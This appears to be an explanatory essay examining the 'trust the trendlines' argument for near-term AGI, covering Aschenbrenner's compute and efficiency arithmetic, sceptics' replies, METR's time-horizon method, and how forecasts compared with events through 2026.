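# "Trust the trendlines" as an argument that AGI is near

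## What the appeal to trendlines says, and the terms needed to judge it

"Trust the trendlines" is a slogan for one way of forecasting when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI is, roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as skilled people. The forecaster takes a quantity that has grown steadily for years, such as the computing power used to train AI models, and fits a line (the trendline) to past measurements. The forecaster then extends the line to find when the quantity will reach a level that would count as AGI, which is usually only a few years away. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had just founded an AI investment firm, gave the argument its best-known wording in June 2024 in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that the few people who foresaw the last decade of progress did nothing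 more than "trust the trendlines", and that thinking AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph".

Several people who make this argument work in AI or close to it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that if the exponential continues, AI will be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years. He added that this is not certain but has a decade-long record behind it, as quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Joel Becker, who works on AI measurement at the evaluation organisation METR, defends the intuition in *Straight lines on graphs*, and the blogger Scott Alexander defends a more modest form of it in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026). The opposition has changed since 2024, when Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* reported a wide consensus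 among experts that AGI would not grow out of the language models of the day. By late 2026, Dan Williams' *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) distinguished two camps of doubters. Some still dismiss the systems as fancy autocomplete or expect deep learning to hit a wall. Others, whom Williams calls responsible sceptics, accept that progress is rapid and doubt only that it leads so soon to superintelligence. He counts Steven Pinker and Arvind Narayanan among them.

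### The argument in four premises

Written out, the argument runs like this:

1. Some measurable quantity has grown at a steady rate.
2. It will go on growing at that rate.
3. At a certain level, the quantity amounts to AGI.
4. The line reaches that level by a certain date.

So AGI arrives by that date. A doubter needs to reject only one of the four.

The record of past growth depends on what people chose to measure, even though it looks like the safest of them. Aschenbrenner mainly tracks computing power and the efficiency of algorithms, while METR tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete. Amodei writes of "general cognitive capabilities", which have no agreed unit. Even someone sympathetic to the argument can have doubts at this step. Becker counts only about 20 effective data points behind METR's trend, which he thinks are too few to tell a real change of pace from noise.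 He also suspects that the tasks that provide most of the signal have come to resemble the tasks that companies train their models on. If so, a more representative set would show slower progress.

The most familiar doubt about trendlines is whether growth will continue. Alexander quotes, in order to answer it, the slogan that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids, meaning that every growth process meets a limit and flattens out. Aschenbrenner himself concedes that the trendlines may break, and names a shortage of training text as a possible limit. Trendlines can also break upwards. In March 2025, Benjamin Todd published figures for what a "continuation of trend" would mean for AI by the end of 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he found that progress had been faster than those figures implied.

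The argument also assumes that a rising number leads to AGI. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), objects that models manage far shorter tasks in real work inside OpenAI and Google than extrapolations from benchmarks would suggest. If he is right, benchmark scores could keep rising without models gaining the ability that matters. The forecast also depends on how AGI is defined. Aschenbrenner defines it as a system that could fully do the job of an AI researcher or engineer, and allows that robotics might take longer. Amodei's phrase, "better than humans at essentially everything", sets a higher standard, so the same trend would meet the two definitions at different times.

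Someone who accepts all of this can still dispute the predicted date, because it depends on exactly where the threshold for AGI is set and which past period is used to fit the trend.

### Three strengths of the claim

People defend claims of quite different strength with the same slogan.

The most modest version of the appeal is that, without better information, we should expect the trend to continue. Alexander holds this view. He thinks the best forecast comes from understanding the process that generates the trend, such as how fast a disease spreads and how many people remain susceptible in an epidemic. Where nobody has that understanding, he falls back on Lindy's law, the rule that something of unknown lifespan should on average last about as long again as it has already lasted.

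A bolder claim is that trends predict better than expert intuition or theories of mechanism. According to Becker, few people reach this view by reasoning. They come to accept it after repeatedly seeing straight lines outperform their own predictions. Aschenbrenner says something similar about research on algorithms, where each discovery looks random and each obstacle insurmountable, yet the long-run total falls on a straight line. This claim is about track records, and it is much harder to accept than Alexander's. On this view, an engineer who believes she knows why growth is about to stop should give more weight to the line than to her reasons.

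The boldest claim gives a date for AGI. Near the start, *From GPT-4 to AGI* calls it "strikingly plausible" that AI will be able to do an AI researcher's work by 2027. Towards the end, it says more firmly, "We are on course for AGI by 2027", but immediately warns that the error bars are large. Amodei asserts only what follows if the exponential continues, and leaves open whether it will.

Predicting a date for AGI requires all four premises. The two weaker claims concern only whether growth will continue, so a person could think the trendline is the best available guide to next year's benchmark scores without having an opinion about when AGI will arrive.

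### Reading the graphs

A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. The pace is usually given as a doubling time, the time the quantity takes to double. On an ordinary axis, such growth looks flat for a long time and then rises steeply. On a log scale, equal distances represent equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth plotted this way is a straight line whose slope is the growth rate, and the slogan's "trendlines" are straight lines of this kind.

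Forecasters often measure growth in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. Ten is about 2 to the power 3.32, so a tenfold rise takes about 3.32 doubling times. With a doubling time of seven months, that is about 23 months. Aschenbrenner estimates that the computing power for leading AI systems grows by roughly half an OOM a year, which means it doubles about every seven months.

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It has grown at a similar pace. Williams gives its doubling time as roughly seven months since 2019 and three to four months since 2024. At the faster pace, a tenfold rise takes 10 to 13 months.

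If AGI required a level a thousand times today's on some such measure, reaching it would take about ten doublings, or about 70 months if each takes seven months and 35 if each takes three and a half. Misjudging the required level by a factor of ten would move the date by about 23 months at the slower pace and 12 at the faster one.

A sigmoid, or S-curve, starts out almost exponential, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. Its inflection point is where it stops steepening. Alexander's example is the total number of cases in an epidemic, which stops growing once almost everyone has caught the disease. Growth is superexponential if its doubling time gets shorter. Some forecasters expect AI progress to take this form if AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors.

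The table follows three made-up quantities that all start at 1 and double, or very nearly double, in the first seven months.

| Months | Exponential (doubles every 7 months) | Sigmoid (ceiling at 100) | Superexponential (each doubling takes 10% less time than the last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 14 | 4 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| 21 | 8 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 28 | 16 | 14 | 29 |
| 42 | 64 | 39 | 415 |
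| 56 | 256 | 72 | about 40,000 |

After *t* months the exponential is 2^(*t*/7) and the sigmoid is 100 / (1 + 99 × 2^(−*t*/7)). For the first year or so the three curves are hard to tell apart, and noisy measurements would make it harder still. The sigmoid reaches its inflection point at half its ceiling, after about 46 months. On a log scale it bends earlier, and its proportional growth rate has already fallen by a quarter when it reaches a quarter of its ceiling. The superexponential bends upwards, and its formula cannot hold for long because the successive doubling times (7 months, 6.3, 5.67 and so on) add up to 70 months, at which point the quantity would be infinite.

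### Inside view, outside view and reference class

The standard story about these terms comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's *Beware the 'inside view'*. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a school curriculum on judgment and decision making. After about a year he asked the members to estimate privately how long a finished draft would take, and their answers centred on two years. They had based their estimates on their own plan, chapters and pace so far. He and Amos Tversky later called forecasting from the particulars of the case at hand the inside view. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argue in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* that it makes forecasts overly optimistic because it anchors people to their plans and leads them to neglect past statistics.

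One member of the team, Seymour Fox, knew of other groups that had tried to build a curriculum from scratch. When Kahneman asked how they had done, Fox estimated that about 40 percent had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. This is the outside view, which means judging a case by how similar cases turned out and setting aside its own details. The book took eight more years. Kahneman calls the close match a fluke and argues for the outside view on general grounds.

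The similar cases make up the reference class, and their average result gives a starting estimate, which the forecaster then adjusts for how the case at hand differs. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, found the same habit in his most accurate volunteers, the "superforecasters". *Ten Commandments for Aspiring Superforecasters* (Tetlock and Gardner, 2015) describes them as routinely asking how often things of this sort happen in situations of this sort. Tetlock and Gardner's example, which the economist Bryan Caplan quotes in Econlib's *outside first* (2015), is estimating whether a family owns a pet. A superforecaster starts with the share of American households that do, about 62 percent, and only then looks at the family. The method depends on choosing a suitable reference class, a condition Kahneman himself states.

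It isn't obvious whether extrapolating a trendline counts as the outside view or the inside view. Caplan treats long-run trends as the outside view and prefers them to the latest news. But Kahneman's team extrapolated from the two chapters it had written, and he gives that as an example of the inside view going wrong. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, collected the ways in which people he talked to used the two terms. He listed plain trend extrapolation under the outside view, and extrapolation with an argument for why this trend is the right one under the inside view. He advised dropping both terms and naming the method.

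Both camps in the AGI debate have claimed the outside view. The forum post *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* describes the case for short timelines as an "outside view, straight-lines-on-graphs argument" and argues that the outside view does not support it. In 2026 its author added, "It looks like I was wrong!" Williams describes a sceptical starting point, that crazy things rarely happen, which is also on Kokotajlo's outside list. It is based on the large class of extraordinary predictions, while the trendline is based on the past values of a single quantity.

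### Burden of proof

In argumentation theory, the burden of proof determines which side in a dispute must give reasons, and how strong those reasons must be to persuade the other side reasonably (Walton, 1988). *Burden of Proof* gives the example of a customer who says she left a dress at the cleaner's but has lost the receipt. The cleaner's books show no dress, and the judge finds for the cleaner because the customer had to prove she delivered it. She would have committed a fallacy if she had argued that she must have delivered the dress because the cleaner could not prove otherwise. Both arguments draw a conclusion from missing proof, but they differ in whether the side that lacked proof was the one required to provide it.

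A claim has a presumption in its favor if it stands until someone gives a reason against it. In *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation*, Godden and Walton (2007) trace the modern idea to Richard Whately, a nineteenth-century archbishop, who insisted that a presumption is not a "preponderance of probability". A court, for example, presumes that a defendant is innocent without holding that most defendants are. Saying that the trendline is the most likely future is therefore different from saying that doubters must justify their doubt. Aschenbrenner and Alexander each make both claims.

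Courts have rules about who must prove what. Alfred Sidgwick objected in 1884 that nobody has the authority to set such rules for everyday argument, so placing the burden on an opponent amounts to asking for proof "as a favour" (quoted in Godden and Walton). If the opponent declines, the only consequences are that the claim goes untested and an inquiring audience stays unconvinced.

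## Aschenbrenner's essay of June 2024

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner reaches his date of 2027 by splitting AI progress into three parts and adding them up, which he calls "counting the OOMs". Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a company uses to train a model. Algorithmic efficiency improves when better methods reach the same performance with fewer operations. "Unhobbling" is his word for changes that let a model make fuller use of abilities it already has, such as giving it tools or letting it work through a problem in steps.

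He multiplies the first two parts to get what he calls effective compute. A method that needs a tenth of the operations adds one OOM, as does a training run ten times as large. He compares the four years before GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, with the four years after it. If effective compute grows as much in the second period as in the first, he expects an equally large gain in ability.

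### The sums

Aschenbrenner relies on compute estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field. The group puts GPT-2 (2019) at about 4 × 10^21 operations, GPT-3 (2020) at about 3 × 10^23, and GPT-4 at between 8 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^25. He puts the total increase at 3,000 to 10,000 times, or 3.5 to 4 OOMs. This growth was about twice as fast as the longer-run rate of half an OOM a year. He considers the faster growth unusual because OpenAI went from a fairly small experiment with GPT-2 to filling an entire data centre with GPT-3. He assumes the slower rate through the end of 2027. He thinks 2 more OOMs are very likely, with computing clusters that cost tens of billions of dollars, and 3 are plausible, with clusters that cost $100 billion or more.

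The best public record of algorithmic efficiency comes from ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Between 2012 and 2021, researchers cut the compute needed to reach a given score by about half an OOM a year, or a factor of 100 over four years. Epoch AI found a similar rate for language models, with wider error bars. Aschenbrenner credits efficiency with 1 to 2 OOMs between GPT-2 and GPT-4 and expects 1 to 3 more by the end of 2027.

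| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | Four years at the trend rates | Aschenbrenner's forecast to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5–4 OOMs | 2 | 2 to 3 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1–2 OOMs | 2 | 1 to 3, best guess 2 |
| Effective compute | 4.5–6 OOMs | 4 | 3 to 6, best guess about 5 |
| Unhobbling | from raw model to chatbot | no number | from chatbot to agent |

The two trend rates give 4 OOMs in four years, an increase of 10,000 times. Aschenbrenner's headline best guess is 5 OOMs, or 100,000 times. Reaching 5 requires either compute or efficiency to hit the top of its range while the other stays at 2, or both to beat the trend by half an OOM. Aschenbrenner doesn't say which he has in mind. An increase of 5 OOMs would match the earlier jump, which measured 4.5 to 6, but the trend rates alone don't produce a second jump of that size in four years.

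A more charitable way to fix the arithmetic is to count from March 2023 to December 2027. That is four and three-quarter years, which yields nearly 5 OOMs at one OOM a year. But Aschenbrenner counts four years throughout.

Aschenbrenner gives figures for individual unhobbling techniques but no total. People rated a small model trained on human feedback as highly as a model more than 100 times its size without that training, and prompting a model to reason in steps could be worth more than a tenfold increase in effective compute on maths problems. These figures come from different tests, and he admits that they are hard to put on one scale. He still judges the gains from unhobbling to be at least roughly as large as those from compute.

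His boldest estimate concerns how long a model spends thinking about a problem. GPT-4 could make good use of a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning, which he equates with a few minutes of human thought. Using millions of tokens, the equivalent of months of work, would take 4 more OOMs of computing while the model answers. In the board game Hex, about 1.2 OOMs of extra computing during play had replaced 1 OOM of training. If language models behaved similarly, he reckons, the 4 OOMs might be worth 3 OOMs of training, as much as the top of his range for compute.

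### Where the measurements end

Training compute is a physical quantity, though outsiders have to estimate it and their figures for GPT-4 differ by a factor of five. Efficiency is harder to measure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it by how much less training compute a new method needs to reach a fixed level of capability. That reduction can depend on the size of the training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a method that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. If many methods behave like that, the two trendlines that Aschenbrenner adds together are not independent, and slower growth in compute would also slow the gains in efficiency.

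Aschenbrenner gives the instruction "Trust the trendline" in his passage on algorithmic efficiency. The plural version, near the start of the essay, describes what the early believers in deep learning did. The advice therefore concerns a quantity that the leading companies had stopped publishing and whose record for language models had wide error bars. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which measured it, is more cautious. It calls it unclear whether similar rates will continue, since that depends on how fast investment grows and how far AI can replace human researchers. Aschenbrenner is optimistic because he thinks research spending is rising quickly enough to make up for the easy discoveries running out.

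Aschenbrenner needs a second scale to connect effective compute to AGI, so he compares models to people. He likens GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high schooler, and extends the series to an AI researcher. He remarks that AI is growing up about three times as fast as a child. He calls the comparison with human intelligence "difficult and flawed" but still informative.

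Each step along the compute axis is a tenfold increase, but no experiment shows that getting from high school to a research job takes as many steps as getting from preschool to high school. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues more generally that calling one improvement in AI capability as large as another requires a scale like Celsius, on which one more degree always means the same thing, and that nobody has such a scale. Aschenbrenner's partial answer is that OpenAI showed performance on coding problems improving predictably over six orders of magnitude of compute. That is good evidence that more compute brings better scores, but it doesn't show which score would amount to doing a researcher's job.

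The idea of hobbling also makes the school labels hard to test. When GPT-4 fails at something any teenager can do, Aschenbrenner can reply that the raw intelligence is mostly there but the model cannot yet apply it. The label then describes a hypothetical version of GPT-4 without those limits, which nobody has used.

### The limits he concedes

Aschenbrenner's longest caveat is that companies were running out of text. Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a public copy of much of the internet, holds over 100 trillion, but removing duplicates leaves about 30 trillion, and much of that is junk. Training on the same text again brings almost no further gain after about 16 passes. He writes that models would plateau without a new approach, despite the investment, and he sees "a very real chance" of that happening.

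Aschenbrenner still bets that a shortage of training data won't stop progress. Company insiders seem confident, and he thinks models could learn more from the same text if they studied it as people study a dense textbook, slowly and with practice problems. He compares this to AlphaGo, the Go program that first imitated human games and then improved by playing millions of games against itself. He also argues that deep learning has got past every supposed wall so far. This repeats the trendline argument, so it doesn't answer the worry that this wall differs from the earlier ones.

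In an addendum, Aschenbrenner makes a forecast that people who quote the slogan tend to leave out: he expects the trend to slow in the early 2030s. He argues that spending on a single cluster cannot grow far beyond a trillion dollars, that chips can be specialised for AI only once, and that most of the talented people will already work in the field. He calls these one-time gains, and if they don't bring AGI within five to ten years, he thinks it "might be a long way out". He therefore claimed only that the trend would last long enough to reach AGI.

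### The record of the doubters

Alongside the calculation, Aschenbrenner argues that skeptics of deep learning have repeatedly been wrong. He writes that the few who saw progress coming were "scoffed at", that the trendlines held "despite naysayers at every turn", and that the lesson of the decade is that "you should never bet against deep learning". He supports this with a footnote of failed predictions. In 2022 the AI researcher Yann LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" would be unable to reason about physical interactions, which by Aschenbrenner's account GPT-4 did a year later. The economist Bryan Caplan bet in January 2023 that no AI would get an A on his midterm exams by 2029, and GPT-4 got one two months later. Aschenbrenner also cites forecasters who badly underestimated progress on a test of competition maths.

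Well-informed people named tasks that they said deep learning would not manage, and they soon turned out to be wrong. That is a reason to discount the next such prediction, especially if it is made on the same grounds. Todd reports a later example. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. He adds that AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

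None of this shows when AGI will arrive. Caplan would have lost his bet whether AI takes over research in 2027 or in 2047. Aschenbrenner also lists doubts that proved wrong without counting those that proved right or the enthusiasts' predictions that failed, so a reader can't work out how often doubters are wrong. He also picks out the "prescient individuals" in hindsight. People scoff at bad ideas as well as good ones, so scoffing is no evidence for or against an idea.

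Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, published by the national-security outlet Lawfare, disputed the claim that deep learning had overcome every obstacle. He argued that unreliable reasoning and hallucinations (fluent but invented statements) had troubled language models all along. This was a fair correction in August 2024, and later readers could check whether those problems had persisted.

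### The replies of 2024

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of deep learning, responded within a day. His *AGI by 2027?* criticized the essay's comparison of AI models to students at different stages of schooling. He wrote that GPT-4 did some things better than a smart high schooler and some worse, and very few of them reliably. He would not have hired it to work in a restaurant or as a lifeguard, even with a robot body. He thought that a chart with compute on one axis and stages of schooling on the other "presupposes its own conclusion".

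Marcus is right about the chart, but he goes too far in calling every data point imaginary, because the compute figures are estimates of real training runs. The jobs example is weaker than it looks, since Aschenbrenner's AGI only has to do AI research. Kannegieter made the same objection better by pointing out that a teenager can't write a grocery list in iambic pentameter but can be trusted not to invent cases for a legal brief. A model's strengths and weaknesses are so unlike ours that it has no single place on a human scale.

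Other objections concerned whether progress would continue at all. Three weeks after Aschenbrenner's essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published "AI scaling myths", subtitled "Scaling will run out. The question is when." Its introduction, quoted in *Problems with so-called AI scaling laws* (2024), gives three reasons to doubt that existing trends would lead to AGI: people had misread what research on scaling shows, developers seemed to be at the limit of good training data, and the industry was under strong pressure to make models smaller.

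The point about size now looks perceptive, given how little compute some leading models of 2026 needed. But smaller training runs did not slow progress, and models have kept getting better at predicting text despite the shortage of data. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, compares Anthropic's record with OpenAI's and finds that the prediction error falls over time at both companies.

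Marcus also argued that progress was "already behind the curve". GPT-4 had existed since August 2022, and he could think of no measure on which any model of 2024 beat it by as much as it had beaten the best models of 2020. However, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 percent acceleration to April 2024, two months before Marcus wrote. It tracks the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number.

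Kannegieter made the most detailed objections. He wrote flatly that language models cannot reason. GPT-4 scored no higher than 10 percent on arithmetic with numbers of five or more digits, and the best model scored 43 percent on ARC, a set of abstract puzzles, against a human average of 84. He thought hallucinations would make automated research fail, because a system that builds new work on its own fabrications soon accumulates more of them. He also thought access to tools would not help a model that could not tell which results to believe.

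By the end of 2026, the claim that these models cannot reason is no longer tenable, at least for anyone who judges reasoning by its results. His conclusion was more moderate. He called none of the obstacles unsolvable and said that solving them would take new tools and more time. The tools came sooner than he expected. In late 2024, companies began to release reasoning models, trained through reinforcement learning (trial and reward) to work through problems at length.

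He also noticed a weakness in the AlphaGo comparison. Go has a clear winner, so a program can tell good play from bad, but most language tasks have no such measure of success, according to the talk that Aschenbrenner cites. That objection has held up. Answers can be checked in mathematics and much of programming, and AI has beaten the forecasts by the most in mathematics.

### The forecast against events up to December 2026

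#### Compute

According to Stephen Witt in the New Yorker (quoted in Varun, *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, 2026), spending on AI infrastructure has come to rival the American defence budget, as Aschenbrenner predicted it would by 2027. But not all training runs grew to match. Kaplan states that Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier.

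That ceiling is only 2.5 to 12.5 times the estimates for GPT-4, or 0.4 to 1.1 OOMs. Growth at half an OOM a year since March 2023 would have produced about 1.9 OOMs. The comparison is limited because the figure is Anthropic's alone and "most" leaves room for exceptions. In the discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more. But backslashN notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as the first stage of training, so it doesn't leave out a large part of the total.

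Kaplan concludes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years, although he still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for research. Outside estimates of efficiency gains have also risen. Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates about sixfold a year, or 0.8 OOMs, compared with the 0.5 Aschenbrenner assumed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025. It measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls, and it includes post-training.

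If the sixfold annual rate held from March 2023 to December 2026, efficiency contributes about 2.9 OOMs. Adding the compute of a Claude model just under Kaplan's ceiling brings the total to between 3.3 and 4.0. Aschenbrenner's trend rates imply 3.75 for the same period, so his total is about right, though compute grew more slowly than he assumed and efficiency faster. This estimate is rough, and the sixfold figure probably includes some gains that he would have called unhobbling, because it is based on benchmark scores.

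#### Benchmarks

Aschenbrenner's most successful predictions were about what models would be able to do. He expected them to outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026 and to beat people with PhDs at solving problems. *Retrospective Book Review*, written by a newsletter author in autumn 2025, judged the first prediction already correct for homework and exams, and named a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad as the biggest surprise. A year later, according to Todd, the best score on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, had risen to 94 percent from 40 percent at the end of 2025.

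Aschenbrenner himself gave little weight to such results. In a footnote, he predicted that AI would saturate every existing benchmark by 2027, but added that this mostly reflects how hard it is to write difficult tests.

#### Agents

Aschenbrenner expected something like a "drop-in remote worker" by 2027, an AI that joins a company, learns the job and works alone on projects for weeks. In autumn 2025, *Retrospective Book Review* considered this the big remaining gap, since agents given tasks on the internet mostly failed. The gap has narrowed, at least in software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes agents that run code and hand hours of work to other agents, and reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025.

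He also wrote that AGI would be able to automate basically all jobs that people can do remotely. Todd finds no large effect on employment or GDP so far. Aschenbrenner expected little economic effect at first, because fitting half-capable models into a business is laborious, and then a sudden jump once AI could do a remote worker's whole job. This is a reasonable account of how firms adopt technology, but it also means that the lack of a large effect on the labour market in 2026 can't count as evidence against his forecast.

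#### Automated AI research

The deadline for the essay's central claim is still a year away. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Those figures depend on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

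METR's outside check, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out in November. It finds capabilities improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributes most of the speed-up to AI's help with research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the uncertainty range as 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) gets superintelligence within a year from a naive extrapolation in which the acceleration compounds.

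The blogger nostalgebraist offers a less dramatic reading in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, observing that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's showed a similar doubling only in late 2025. If AI researchers had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, we might expect the frontier to move four times as fast as before 2024. Each company shows just one doubling, so Anthropic may simply have benefited from reasoning training later. METR's attribution deserves weight because METR saw internal data that nostalgebraist did not. But outsiders can't check the attribution properly, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

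Aschenbrenner has since gone beyond extending straight trendlines. In a letter to investors dated 24 November 2026, described in Faisal's *AI Is Now Building Itself* (2026), he argues that AI is speeding up its own development and that 2027 could bring three years' worth of progress. He has a great deal of money invested in the outcome. His fund lost 65 percent in the third quarter of 2026 but was still up 88.5 percent for the year through September. Those returns are weak evidence for or against AGI being near because, as Witt describes it, the fund bought shares in data-centre suppliers and bet against vulnerable software firms. Those bets could make money from spending and investors' expectations alone, whether or not AI ever does a researcher's job.

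### When the result comes from a different mix of causes

*Retrospective Book Review* asks whether Aschenbrenner would be vindicated if the leap in ability arrives by the end of 2027 and comes entirely from unhobbling. The question has become more pressing because his main chart shows only the effective compute of base models, which are models after the first stage of training. Kaplan's figures show that such a chart can miss large differences in ability. Base models are scored by their loss, the error they make in predicting text, where lower is better. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. GPT-4.5 has by far the lowest loss of the four models compared, 0.876, but scores 137, while the reasoning model o3 scores 149 with a loss of 0.902.

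Aschenbrenner anticipated this. He wrote that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach models to plan and correct their own errors, and that unhobbling and algorithmic efficiency together might already account for most of the gains. He could also reply that the overall trend doesn't depend on any one source of improvement, because when one gets expensive, companies put their money into another and the total keeps rising.

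That reply would be stronger if he had extrapolated a measured total, but he extrapolated compute and efficiency separately and added the third part by judgement. The models' abilities did not follow a straight line either. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models. A forecaster who extended the capability trend of 2022 to 2024 would have predicted too little progress. Aschenbrenner claimed that believing in straight lines would be enough, but he did better than such a forecaster because he had a good inside view of the technology and of what companies would fix next.

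The mix of causes also affects what to expect after 2027. Aschenbrenner expects progress to slow in the 2030s mainly because of limits on spending and chips. If better methods now account for most of the progress, those limits may slow it later than he thought, unless the methods need ever larger training runs to produce gains, as in Davidson's example. The long record of growing compute gives little guidance on this, because companies have trained reasoning models on a large scale only since 2024.

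## METR's time-horizon chart, 2025 to 2026

Aschenbrenner extended trendlines for compute and efficiency, then had to judge how much ability those inputs would produce. In March 2025, METR published a trendline for ability itself. Its chart plots how long a software task each leading model can complete against the model's release date. Extending that line avoids the doubtful step of inferring ability from compute and efficiency, at least for the kind of work in METR's tests.

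### How METR makes the chart

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all of which a program can score. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files, take a person a few seconds. One that takes nearly an hour is writing a program to convert data from one format to another, with only example files to show the rules. One that takes eight hours is making a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster.

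METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and times them. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts as the task's length, because one very slow attempt distorts a geometric mean less than an ordinary average. If nobody has finished a task, a researcher usually estimates its length. The professionals are new to the work, as a freelancer or a new employee would be, and people who know the code can be much quicker. On some of METR's own programming jobs, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code.

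Each model then attempts every task several times. It succeeds less often as the tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve to the decline. For a task of length *t*, the curve gives a probability of success of

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

METR finds the values of *h* and *β* that best fit each model's results. At *t* = *h* the probability is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. The slope *β* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For a model with a horizon of one hour and a slope of 0.86, the formula predicts success in 77% of attempts at 15-minute tasks and 23% at four-hour tasks. Predicted success reaches 80% at 12 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon, which is about the ratio Kwa and colleagues found. To estimate how much chance could have affected a result, METR repeatedly resamples the tasks and attempts and refits the curve, which gives a confidence interval.

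Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The slope of that line gives the doubling time.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, though it is often misread as how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people. The horizon marks even odds of success on average across tasks of that length, not on each task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

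### From 50 minutes to a working week

In March 2025 the leading model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of around 50 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and thought the pace might have picked up in 2024. Their extension of the trend, which they called naive, reached a horizon of 167 hours, a month of full-time work, between late 2028 and early 2031.

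A work month is about 200 times as long as 50 minutes, so the time horizon would have to double about 7.6 times to reach it. At seven months per doubling, that would take about 53 months, until the summer of 2029. At 3.6 months per doubling, the pace in the latest update, it would take about 27 months, until roughly June 2027.

In August 2025, the AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that time horizons were doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and every 210 days over the longer run. He had seen reasonably compelling arguments that much larger reinforcement-learning runs would bring horizons of eight hours by then. The horizon of GPT-5, the newest model, was little more than a quarter of that, so he concluded that progress had sped up somewhat, but not by much.

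At the end of January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of 228 tasks, which it calls Time Horizon 1.1. Of these, 31 take eight hours or longer, up from 14 in the previous set. METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 percent and Claude Opus 4.5's rose by 11 percent, to 5 hours 20 minutes, while the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent. As a result, the trendline since 2023 became steeper, although the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

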